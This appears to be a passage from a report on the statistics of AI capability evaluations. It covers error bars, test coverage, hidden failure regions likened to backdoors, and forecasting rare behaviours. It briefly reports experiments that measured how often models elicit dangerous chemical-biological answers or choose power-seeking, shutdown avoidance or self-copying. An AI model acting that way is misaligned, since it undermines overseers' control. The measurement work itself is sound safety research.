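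### Results that rise and fall together

The evaluator in the flaw-finding example ran each of forty tasks five times and saw 90 successes in 200 runs. If she treats the runs as independent, she gets a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. But if the model always solved eighteen tasks and never solved the other twenty-two, the correct standard error is 7.9 points. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing models, treats repeated runs of one question as a cluster, a group of results that tend to succeed or fail together. The simplest remedy is to average the runs of each task and compute the standard error from the forty averages.

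Different questions can form a cluster too. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. For such tests, Miller recommends clustered standard errors. The calculation starts with the ordinary variance of the mean score. For every pair of questions within a cluster, it multiplies the two scores' deviations from the mean. It then adds the sum of these products, divided by the square of the total number of questions, to the variance. When scores within a cluster tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

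Clustering increases the standard error more on some tests than on others. On DROP, a reading test, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points for Anthropic's models, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula. On MGSM, which sets the same 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%.

Errors of this kind may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines produce standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small. If so, correct error bars would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the published ones.

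### Comparing models on the same tasks

Chance in the choice of tasks affects a comparison less if both models attempt the same tasks. Suppose model A solves 20 of 40 tasks and model B solves 24, with one run each. If the evaluator treats the two scores as independent, the 10-point difference has a standard error of 11 points. But if B solved every task that A solved and 4 more, the two models had the same result on 36 tasks. Miller recommends computing the difference on each task and taking the standard error of those differences, which here is 4.7 points. Pairing helps because the models mostly solve and fail the same tasks. If B had instead solved 12 tasks that A failed and failed 8 that A solved, the standard error would still be 11 points.

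A paired comparison on a small sample is still uncertain. A difference of 10 points with a standard error of 4.7 just passes the usual test of significance, but the result depends on only four tasks. If the models were equally good, each of the four would be as likely to favour A as B, and all four would favour the same model one time in eight. Bowyer and colleagues also found that the normal formula performs badly for paired comparisons on small tests.

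Repeated runs help more once the evaluator has paired the tasks. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If the evaluator treats the scores as separate, two typical models that score around 50% must differ by 11 points to pass the usual significance test. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that the prediction noise left after pairing is typically larger than the data noise. This fits the all-or-nothing results on GAIA, because pairing cancels the differences in task difficulty that affect both models alike.

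An evaluator can also calculate in advance how many tasks a comparison needs. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number is about 7.85 times the variance of the per-task differences, divided by the square of the difference to be detected. In Miller's example, which has no run-to-run variation, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. That figure uses a variance of 1/9, but the example's stated assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the number to about 730. With similar assumptions and ordinary run-to-run variation, a forty-task test would have the same 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if that difference were at least about 29 points with one run per task, or 15 points with ten.

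Comparing several models also raises the risk of a false alarm. Six models make fifteen pairs, and if each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one is quite likely. *evalci* adjusts for the number of comparisons, including those the user might not have reported. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's methods by fitting one statistical model to all the scores.

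### Pooling tasks with HiBayES

Three or ten runs give a poor estimate of a model's success rate on any one task. A hierarchical Bayesian model improves the estimate by using results from the other tasks. Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, which assigns a plausibility to each possible value before the results come in, and combines it with the results to give a posterior. The posterior gives a 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the assumptions are right. In a hierarchical model, the tasks' success rates come from a shared distribution, and the analysis estimates its centre and spread along with the rates themselves.

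Suppose a model passes one task in all three runs and averages 50% across the whole test. The raw estimate of its success rate on that task is 100%. A pooled estimate, which also uses results from the other tasks, is lower. It is 71% if success rates on the other tasks mostly lie in the middle of the range (a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 2), and 97% if the model almost always passes or almost always fails most of them (both parameters equal to 0.1). Statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage. It is strongest when a task has few runs and success rates are similar across tasks.

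Luettgau's team at the UK AI Security Institute built HiBayES, a software package for such models. It can represent several levels at once, such as repeated runs within tasks and tasks within subject areas. Using 11,650 results from GAIA, the team found that a statistical model that draws a separate success rate for each task from a Beta distribution fitted the all-or-nothing data better than a simpler one. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) used HiBayES on other agent tests and also chose a model of this type.

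The researchers have to choose the priors, and on a small test the choice can decide the result. For example, Luettgau and colleagues estimate how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet does at coding and reasoning. Their prior for its overall average is mild, with most of the probability on success rates between roughly 12% and 88%. Their prior for the spread between the two subjects is much tighter, and makes a standard deviation above about five percentage points (for scores near 50%) very unlikely. But the model scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning.

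The 8,025 answers were enough to override the prior, but with only twenty answers per subject, the same prior would have pulled the two estimates close together and hidden most of a real difference. Luettgau and colleagues answer the general objection to priors by pointing out that other researchers can see and criticise them. They also recommend checking what scores the priors imply before fitting the model. That check would catch the problem here only if someone already thought a difference of 37 points was plausible.

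Pooling also assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to help predict results on another. If a model fails thirty routine tasks and passes one dangerous task, shrinkage lowers its estimated success rate on the dangerous one, which would be a serious mistake if that task calls for a different skill. Luettgau and colleagues also treat two models as equivalent when one credible interval lies inside the other, which is unsafe on small tests. Two models that each succeed in five of ten runs have identical intervals, from about 23% to 77% with a uniform prior, but their true success rates could be far apart.

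Some evidence suggests that hierarchical models work well with little data. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared one with the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole clusters to see how much the result varies. The hierarchical model's estimates of how much reasoning helps on an agent benchmark were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This doesn't show that the estimates were accurate, because a strong prior keeps estimates stable even when the prior is wrong.

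### One success in k runs, or k out of k

Readers sometimes need a figure other than the average success rate. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which is relevant when an attacker can keep trying. Pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed, which is relevant to a company that needs an agent to do a job correctly every day. For a task with success rate p and independent runs, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k.

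If the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint's true completion rate on The Last Ones is 60%, its pass@5 is 99% and its pass^5 is 8%. Both figures are uncertain because the 60% estimate comes from ten attempts. The Wilson interval of 31% to 83% gives a pass@5 between about 85% and nearly 100%, and a pass^5 between 0.3% and 40%.

For a test with many tasks, the evaluator has to calculate these figures for each task and then average them, because they can't be calculated from the mean score alone. Two models can both average 50%, but one that always solves the same half of the tasks and never the rest has a pass@5 of 50%, while one that has a 50% chance of solving each task on each run has a pass@5 of 97%. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) warn in *Don't Pass@k* that pass@k often gives unstable rankings when runs are few. They propose estimating the underlying success rate instead and reporting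 it with a credible interval.

### What developers report

Some developers now publish error bars, but the labels can be hard to interpret. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* quotes Anthropic's label for recent benchmark results, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". A reader cannot tell from this label whether the bars show standard errors or confidence intervals. In a large test, one standard error either side of the score covers the true score only about 68% of the time, and a 95% interval is almost twice as wide. Scale AI publishes a plus-or-minus figure that its leaderboard labels only as a "range".

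The phrase "within problems" suggests that Anthropic resampled the runs of each problem and kept the set of problems fixed. If so, the bars leave out data noise, which accounts for most of the uncertainty when a model always solves some problems and never solves others. These examples concern benchmark scores, so they don't show whether the system cards of 2026, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, generally give intervals for tests of dangerous capabilities. When a system card gives no interval, a reader can still calculate a rough one if the developer states the numbers of tasks, runs and successes.

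Intervals of this kind don't account for a biased grader. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes the status quo in AI evaluation as either giving no estimate of uncertainty or applying statistics directly to the raw scores of a model that acts as judge. If such a judge passes 10% of failed runs and makes no other mistakes, a model with a true success rate of 40% will score about 46%. More runs will only narrow the interval around the wrong number, so people also need to check a sample of the judge's decisions.

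## How much of the space of possible tasks can a finite test cover?

A test does not have to grow with the task family it represents. Suppose an evaluator could draw tasks completely at random from the family and give the model one run at each. Hoeffding's bound, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far luck can move her score from the model's true average success rate. The chance of an error of ε or more is at most

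2 × exp(−2nε²)

where n is the number of tasks. For an error of 5 percentage points (ε = 0.05), this chance falls to 5% at n = 738. About 740 independent tasks therefore fix the average to within 5 points at 95% confidence, and the size of the family does not enter the formula. The number is the same for ten thousand possible tasks as for ten trillion, just as a pollster needs about as many respondents for a country as for a large city.

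The bound holds for any model and any pattern of success rates, so it is more demanding than the intervals for a fixed test, which use the observed scores. Keeping the error to at most 10 points requires 185 tasks, while keeping it to at most 1 point requires about 18,400. With 40 tasks, the bound guarantees only that the error is at most about 21 points in either direction.

The flaw-finding tasks came in 6,000 combinations of language, flaw type, program size and hint. A random sample of 740 tasks would leave at least 5,260 combinations untested. This would not bias the estimated average, because random draws favour no combination over another. But the sample would contain almost no information about any single combination, and it could not support a claim that the model always succeeds or always fails. This approach also assumes that someone can draw tasks at random from the family.

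### Families that nobody has listed

A sampling frame is the list or procedure that statisticians use to draw a sample, such as an electoral roll for a poll. Nobody has a list of all cyberattacks, and it isn't clear what one would include. Two attacks on the same network with different tools could count as one entry or two, and the attacks that matter most for a new model may not have happened yet.

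The evaluator could narrow her claim until a sampling frame exists. For example, she might draw 740 entries at random from a public database of memory errors that programmers have reported and fixed. The arithmetic would then be valid for reported errors, but not for the unreported ones that attackers value. Those may have gone unreported because they are harder to find, and the reported errors are more likely to be in the model's training text.

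Few of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed drew any items at random. The others mostly used items that were available or seemed important. This can bias the score, and adding more tasks chosen the same way does not remove the bias. Suppose that 80% of the programs in a family are small, and a model finds the flaw in 70% of the small programs but only 10% of the large ones. Its average over the whole family is 58%, but a test with equal numbers of small and large programs will give a score of about 40%, however many tasks it has. An evaluator who knows the proportions in the family can correct this by giving the results on small programs more weight. If she doesn't know them, she can't detect the problem from the scores alone.

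In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, the success rate on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, the success rate across a broader population of similar questions. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, NIST considers that common practice often conflates different measures of performance or rests on unstated assumptions. Keller and colleagues use generalised linear mixed models, a form of regression that can estimate the difficulty of each question and divide the variation in scores among its sources. NIST's overview compares the resulting estimates of generalised accuracy with simple averages. Such a model can give a better estimate and a more accurate error bar, but only for a population that the questions represent. It can't measure how much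 the questions differ from the attacks that the evaluator left out.

### Many settings at once

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Wu, Sima and Szpankowski assume that the evaluator knows the whole family of tasks and work out what a finite number of runs can establish.

Their family consists of settings, each of which is a probability distribution over test problems together with a grader. For example, "small companies' networks" and "hospital networks" could be two settings. A model's graded results in each setting follow some distribution, and Wu and colleagues define a capability as any quantity that depends only on these distributions of results across the family. Examples include the list of failure rates for every setting and the worst of those rates. This definition is broader than everyday usage and would also cover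 propensities.

If the settings have nothing in common, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of settings. Wu and colleagues prove this with a family of m settings that contain one problem each. The model fails each problem either slightly more or slightly less than half the time, and a separate coin flip decides which. To learn a failure rate to within ε, the evaluator has to detect a bias of about that size, which takes on the order of 1/ε² runs. Results on one problem give no information about the others, so she needs on the order of m/ε² runs in total. Finding only the worst failure rate takes no fewer runs, because she doesn't know in advance which setting it belongs to.

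Under Hoeffding's bound, an evaluator needs about 1,660 tasks per setting, or 166,000 in total, to be within 5 points in all of 100 settings at once with 95% confidence. This is more than the 740 tasks needed for a single setting because any of the hundred estimates could be off. If she treats the 6,000 combinations in the flaw-finding family as separate settings, she needs nearly 15 million tasks.

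Overlap between settings can allow the evaluator to run far fewer tests. Suppose 100 companies take their software from one common pool, and each uses a different half of it. The evaluator can test programs from the whole pool and reuse the results. For any one company, a result counts double if the company uses that program and zero if it doesn't. This is the same correction as for the small and large programs. In general, the weight of a problem z is p(z)/q(z), where p(z) is its probability in the setting and q(z) is its probability in the common pool.

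Large weights make an estimate unstable, because a few results then decide it. The chi-squared divergence between a setting and the pool measures how bad this is. It is the average of (p/q − 1)² over draws from the pool. In the software example the weights are 2 or 0, so the divergence is exactly 1. Wu and colleagues then choose the pool that makes the largest divergence, over all the settings, as small as possible. They call that smallest value V the chi-squared radius of the family, and prove that a number of runs on the order of

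(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

is enough to estimate every failure rate to within ε, where δ is the permitted chance of a mistake. V is zero if all the settings are identical. If no two settings share a problem, V is m − 1, and the formula returns to a cost proportional to m.

Applying Hoeffding's bound to the weighted results shows how much less testing the software example needs. The figures below are for 95% confidence that the error is at most 5 points in every setting at once.

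| Number of settings | Tasks needed if no settings overlap | Tasks needed if each setting is half of a common pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12,000 | 4,800 |
| 100 | 166,000 | 6,600 |
| 6,000 | 14.9 million | 9,900 |

The slow growth in the last column comes from the logarithm, and Wu and colleagues show that no method can avoid the logarithm in general. They can also handle infinitely many settings if a finite number of representatives come close enough to all the rest. Their proof that V is unavoidable covers only evaluators whose choice of tasks meets an overlap condition, roughly that no setting puts far more weight on extremely rare problems than the pool does. They expect that removing this condition will take new techniques.

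An evaluator of cyberattacks could rarely apply the formula directly, because she would need to know the probability of each problem in each setting. The formula also measures overlap between problems, not skills. If two settings pose the same questions, one in English and the other in Swahili, they share no inputs and count as unrelated. Expecting a model to do about equally well in both languages requires an assumption about the model, which these results are meant to avoid.

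### Claims that allow no exceptions

Some claims cover every task in a family, for example that a model always adds correctly or never gives out a certain formula. Wu and colleagues prove that testing such claims from the outside can fail even when the evaluator asks an enormous number of questions.

A pair of whole numbers between zero and about a million can be written in 40 bits, so there are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, such pairs to add. Suppose a model is equally likely to add flawlessly or to fail on one block of 2,001 neighbouring inputs, located at random. It might fail whenever the first number is 614,203 and the second is from 10,000 to 12,000.

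If the evaluator asks T questions, the probability that any of them lands in the block is at most T × 2,001 / 2^40. With 137 million questions, this bound is one in four, so in at least three-quarters of the cases where the model is flawed, she sees only correct answers, as she would from the flawless model. Whatever number of failures she then reports will be more than 1,000 away from at least one of the two true counts, 0 and 2,001. Averaged over both kinds of model, her chance of making an error that large is at least three in eight. Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't help, because a run of correct answers doesn't tell her where to look next.

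The general theorem has the same form. For inputs of n bits and a permitted error of M failures, T questions are too few whenever T × (2M + 1) is at most 2^(n−2). Assuming that the model is simple does not avoid this limit, because the fault is also very simple. Checking whether an input falls inside the block takes only two comparisons, one for each end. The result therefore holds even if the evaluator knows that a small circuit of logic gates could compute where the model fails, and even if she asks far more questions than it would take to describe that circuit.

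For most purposes, a fault of this kind is negligible. A failure rate of 2,001 in 1.1 trillion is just under two in a billion, so a person who asked for a thousand random additions a day would wait about 1,500 years, on average, for a mistake. An evaluator who only wants to know the average failure rate can ask 740 random questions and, if all the answers are right, conclude that the rate is probably below 0.4%. The impossibility matters when the claim is exact, or when somebody knows where the block is and can target it. Wu and colleagues see a similarity to research on backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model.

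The proof also works with success and failure swapped. A model that succeeds only on a block of 2,001 tasks would look completely incapable to nearly everyone who tested it. An attacker would have as much trouble finding the block as the evaluator, unless they had inside knowledge of how to ask.

Knowing something about a model's structure can make a small test sufficient. Suppose the evaluator knows that a model computes whether the number of ones in some fixed set of input positions is odd. If the model uses the wrong set, it is wrong on exactly half of all inputs, and the chance that it answers twenty random questions correctly is about one in a million. Wu and colleagues expect their impossibility result to extend to neural networks, but they haven't proved it, and they leave open which kinds of structure would make a guarantee possible.

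### Whether a few abilities explain many scores

A language model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, so a few underlying abilities might predict performance on many tasks. If so, an evaluator could measure those abilities instead of sampling every part of the task family.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan and colleagues (2024) applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks. This method finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first component accounted for about 80% of the variation, and the first three together for 96.7%. They then predicted a model's score on another task as σ(β·s + α), where s is the list of the model's three component scores, β and α are numbers fitted for that task, and σ is an S-shaped curve that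 rises from 0 to 1. With curves fitted only to weaker models, they predicted the scores of stronger ones on complex tasks more accurately than methods based on model size or training compute.

Those models are now old, but later work on larger collections also finds strong correlations. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) counts the independent directions in a set of scores with a measure called effective dimensionality. If the directions account for shares λ₁, λ₂ and so on of the variation, it equals 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …). Six unrelated benchmarks of equal weight would give 6, while shares of 80%, 10% and 10% give about 1.5. The six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of 4,576 open models, give 1.7. Two of the six, a set of reasoning puzzles and a set of academic questions, rank the models almost identically.

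This finding makes it easier to predict one of the six scores from the others, but it also means that the leaderboard samples a narrower range of abilities than six benchmarks would suggest. A benchmark's labels are a poor guide to how much it covers. Sha and Zhao found that a test of function calling with 20 named categories has an effective dimensionality of 1.5, while a coding benchmark with a single label has one of 29, although only eight or nine of those dimensions can be distinguished from chance.

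The correlation between two benchmarks also depends on which models are compared. Across all the models on the leaderboard, scores on a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark called MuSR have a correlation of about 0.5, but within one selected group of 188 models the correlation is −0.64. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to model size. Large models beat small ones on both tests, which hides the opposite pattern within the group. The overall correlation would therefore mislead an evaluator who used it to predict how a model in that group would score on one test from its score on the other.

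In his Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that earlier methods treated model size as if it were ability. He analysed 4,395 open models on 19 groups of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark. In his "structured capabilities" model, size influences several abilities, which influence the scores, and each group of puzzles has its own error term. An ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores had found one dominant factor that explained 72% of the shared variation. In Kearns's model, the two largest factors explain 41% and 36%.

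He takes this as evidence that the dominant factor was only a stand-in for size. But he also reports a version of the analysis that puts the scores on an S-shaped scale and leaves size out, and its two largest factors explain 41% and 37%. Changing the scale was therefore enough to break up the dominant factor, so the comparison shows little about the role of size.

His test of prediction is more relevant to coverage. He left out each group of puzzles in turn, estimated the models' abilities from the other eighteen groups, and used the weakest 80% of scores on the missing group to predict the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for his method and 1.47 for that of Ruan and colleagues, compared with 3.56 for model size alone. Abilities measured on some tasks therefore carry over to others, at least within one benchmark.

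The evidence that Kearns's method beats the older one is weak. His method had the lower error on 12 of the 19 groups, and a fair coin would give at least 12 heads in 19 flips about 18% of the time. Kearns reports that the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of the advantage comes from a single group of puzzles about sequences of events. His method's error on that group was eleven times its median, so a method that predicts most tasks well can still be badly wrong about one. All the puzzles are multiple-choice, and none concerns safety.

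Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, tested a much wider range, running 65 models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. Each task is a set of questions, such as one subject in an exam. They fitted a statistical model with one general ability and several narrower ones. From a new model's answers to only 16 questions, they could predict its scores on 112 tasks it had not attempted, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. With 16 random questions from a single task, Hoeffding's bound guarantees only that the error on that task is at most about 34 points, at 95% confidence, so using the abilities that tasks share saves a great deal of testing.

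The method needs few questions because, in each round of the experiment, 55 other models had already answered every question, including those in the 112 tasks. Their answers showed how hard each question was and which abilities it required. No such record exists for a newly built attack simulation. Krumdick and colleagues also chose the 16 questions adaptively, based on the model's previous answers, and their main analysis excludes models trained to reason at length before answering. Raising the number of questions from 16 to 128 reduced the average error only from just under 7 points to just under 6. Much of the remaining error probably comes from skills that the shared abilities don't capture, and more questions of the same kind would not remove it.

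Wang (2026) makes the opposing case in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. (This Wang is an independent researcher, not the one who separated data noise from prediction noise.) He compares a benchmark to an X-ray, a flat image of a solid body. Different sets of abilities can produce the same scores, just as different bodies can produce the same image.

On three collections of benchmarks, he measured an effective dimensionality between about 1.9 and 2.6 for all models, but between 2.9 and 4.8 for the stronger half. It reaches 7.1 on a more varied set of 31 benchmarks from Epoch AI. Leaving out weak models reduces the differences in general strength, which makes more specific differences visible. The correlations that make prediction look easy are therefore partly due to including weak models, while evaluators worry about the strongest ones.

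Wang also split twelve benchmarks at random into a visible six and a hidden six, 500 times. In 92% of the splits, the best model on the visible half was not the best on the hidden half. The two leading models were nearly tied, so even a slight change in the mix of benchmarks could reverse their order. The top ten as a group was more stable. On the most recent quarter of the models, a random seven of the twelve benchmarks recovered on average 7.7 of the top ten. The experiment is good evidence against declaring a single winner, but much weaker evidence that models with similar scores have very different abilities.

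Wang's mathematical claims need more caution. He proves an upper limit on how much two models' abilities can differ when their scores are the same. The limit shrinks slowly as benchmarks are added, and with five dimensions, halving it takes sixteen times as many benchmarks. For the twelve-benchmark collection, he calculates a limit of 27.6 units and concludes that no ranking of models closer together than this is secure. But his assumptions place all the models inside a ball with a radius of 7.3 units, so no two can be more than 14.6 units apart. A limit of 27.6 therefore rules nothing out, and it can't show that real models differ by nearly that much. Wang acknowledges that his results concern what benchmarks can distinguish, not what models do.

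On this evidence, the reply to Wu and colleagues holds for averages over familiar kinds of task. A few abilities predict much of how a model will do on another exam or set of puzzles. They are less useful for comparing the strongest models, and almost useless for predicting a skill that no existing benchmark requires, because the analysis can detect a factor only if the tests measure it and the tested models differ on it. The analysis would also miss the fault in the addition example, which would barely change any average.

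### Coverage in practice

Organisations that test for dangerous capabilities are far from running 740 random tasks per setting. In 2024 Apollo Research spoke with developers, government institutes, academics and other evaluators, and found broad agreement that coverage was low. It reported that each kind of risk had far fewer tests than needed, and that those tests covered only a few of the ways harm might occur. Apollo regarded them as spot checks rather than rigorous assessments. Its account relied on informal impressions, not a survey, and because Apollo builds evaluations, it has an interest in more funding for them.

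The reasons were mainly practical. A small research team might need several months to build one good test suite, and running it could take as little as a tenth of the total effort. Apollo also expected the gap to widen if investment did not increase. A more capable model can attempt more kinds of task, so evaluators have more to cover with each generation, and the tasks become harder to build. Apollo still thought that enough money and people could close the gap, if the aim was a probabilistic forecast of what a model can do rather than a strict guarantee.

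Two years later, in July 2026, NIST began inviting researchers and subject experts to contribute original datasets on which it will test leading models, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. NIST keeps the data from developers, which reduces the risk of contamination. The programme addresses part of the bottleneck that Apollo described, because specialists can now supply tests without having to run them. But it does not create a sampling frame, so the collection will reflect who volunteers and what they know, and some dangerous subjects may attract few contributors.

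Coverage of long cyberattacks is still very thin, as AISI had only two simulated networks in May 2026. Broader testing of ordinary tasks has also not settled how well scores predict performance in actual use. In comments on a NIST draft about benchmark evaluations, researchers at Princeton University drew on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They found that their results pointed in the same direction as a growing number of field reports that AI agents do worse in deployment than on benchmarks, but they called the findings preliminary and noted that they had used a limited set of benchmarks.

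None of this quantifies how much coverage has improved since 2024. Calculating a percentage would require a total number of tasks, and for most dangerous capabilities nobody has defined the task family precisely enough to give one. Wu and colleagues recommend that anyone who certifies a capability state which assumptions about the task family the guarantee depends on. For the flaw-finding test, the evaluator would name the database and the period from which she drew her programs, and would claim nothing about other kinds of flaws.

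## Can a small test predict behaviour that appears once in a million uses?

With a random sample of 740 tasks, an evaluator can estimate a model's average success rate to within 5 points, but some behaviours matter even though they are too rare to affect the average. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in answer to one query (a single message from a user) in a million. An evaluator who sends 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of seeing this happen. If users then send 100 million queries, it will happen about 100 times.

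Finding no cases in 1,000 queries offers little reassurance, because the upper bound on the rate is still about 0.3%, which would allow 300,000 cases in 100 million uses. To have a 95% chance of seeing one-in-a-million behaviour at least once, the evaluator would need about three million queries. The grader would also have to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would produce about 300 false alarms, while the evaluator could expect only three real cases.

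Researchers have tried to get around this by extrapolating from near misses, or by making the rare event common in the test and then correcting the estimate for the inflated rate.

### Measuring near misses

Because a model's answers vary, a query that gets a refusal today may get dangerous instructions tomorrow. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. An ordinary test samples one answer per query and may find no instances of the behaviour. Elicitation probabilities are more informative because they distinguish a query that produces the behaviour once in 200 attempts from one that produces it once in a billion.

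The evaluator can estimate this probability by sampling many answers to the same query. If she only cares about one exact sentence, she can instead multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to each of the sentence's tokens in turn. This takes much less compute, because it needs only one pass through the network, but it leaves out all other wordings of the same answer.

The few highest elicitation probabilities usually account for most of the risk. If 999 queries each have a probability of one in a billion and one query has a probability of 1%, that one query is responsible for more than 99.9% of the expected failures. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast how high the highest probabilities will climb as the number of queries grows. From these they derive three quantities:

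- the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among n queries;
- the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%;
- the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure when each of n queries gets one answer. If the elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, it equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

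The aggregate risk can be high even when no single query works reliably, because small probabilities add up over many uses.

### Extending a straight line

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of only three families of curves. Jones and colleagues assume that their data belong to the Gumbel family once they have converted each elicitation probability p into a score:

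ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. In the far tail of a distribution of the Gumbel type, the logarithm of this share falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Here a is negative. Jones and colleagues find a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. One query in n then scores above −(log n + b)/a, and reversing the conversion turns that score back into a probability.

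Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 queries, and the score on her fitted line rises by half a point each time queries become ten times rarer. The first two rows below are within the range of her test, and the rest are extrapolation.

| Share of queries that do at least this well | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
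| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 | 37% |

If she sampled one answer to each of her ten riskiest queries, she would have only about a 3% chance of seeing the behaviour. But the line predicts that a million queries will include one that produces it more than a third of the time.

Ten points are few for such a long extrapolation. Even if the true tail is straight, chance variation in the ten scores makes the slope uncertain by almost half its value. By a rough calculation, moving the slope by up to one standard error either way would put the 37% in the last row anywhere from about 10% to 65%.

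### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tried the method on misuse. They chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances and, for each question, had a model write 100,000 queries that might draw out the answer. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They did this for two Claude models and the base versions of both (the networks before training as assistants). For comparison, they used what they call the log-normal method, which fits a normal curve to all the scores in each sample.

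The straight-line forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (a mean error of 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), and the log-normal forecasts by about 250. The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, so the rest must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. The errors are less alarming in absolute terms, averaging below two percentage points, because most of the probabilities were tiny. The straight-line forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, in 34% of cases, and the log-normal forecasts in 72%.

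The method did better at predicting how often a query would cross a threshold that no query in the sample had reached. For this test, the researchers measured the probability of a key word in the answer, given the words before it. The method's forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average, while the log-normal method's were off by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. For the aggregate risk, with samples of 1,000 queries, the method was off by a factor of about 20 and the log-normal method by about 330.

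Those experiments all relied on exact sentences or key words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 whole answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for the key word. The forecast for the worst query was off by a factor of only 1.5, but it covered at most 10,000 queries. When the highest probability rose from below 50% in the sample to above 50% in the larger set, the method predicted this three times out of four.

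They also forecast propensities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, with 100,000 different system prompts (the standing instructions that a business gives a model). The straight-line method predicted the highest probability of a misaligned choice to within about 15% on average, but for sets of ten questions it did no better overall than the log-normal method. Multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what a model does when it can act freely.

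None of these results directly tests a forecast for one query in a million. The researchers had 100,000 queries per question and extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000. They forecast the aggregate risk for up to 500,000 uses, but they reached that number by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000 queries, so any kind of query missing from those could not appear.

### Estimating an event too rare to sample

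The alternative to extrapolation is to cause the rare event deliberately. Suppose one prompt in a million contains a certain phrase, and the phrase always makes the model fail. An evaluator who knows this can put the phrase into half of her test prompts. About half of the runs will fail, so she gives each failure a weight of two in a million, the same kind of correction as in the example of the shared software pool. Her estimate of the failure rate then averages one in a million, and a hundred runs are enough to get within about 20% of that. Statisticians call this importance sampling. If a second phrase also triggers the failure and she doesn't know about it, her estimate will almost certainly leave it out.

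Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, named the general problem low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate the probability that a model's output has some property, given an exactly specified distribution of inputs, when random sampling would almost never show it. They tested very small models, with one, two and four layers, on inputs made of independently drawn tokens. The rare event was the model choosing a particular next token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs.

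Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation, which doesn't have to find any input that causes the event. One version of extrapolation records the network's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two parts and combines parts from different inputs. If the parts are independent, 65,000 real activations yield over four billion artificial ones, and the evaluator counts how many would produce the rare token. Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling did best. They still saw a use for extrapolation, because some failures may have triggers that no search can find.

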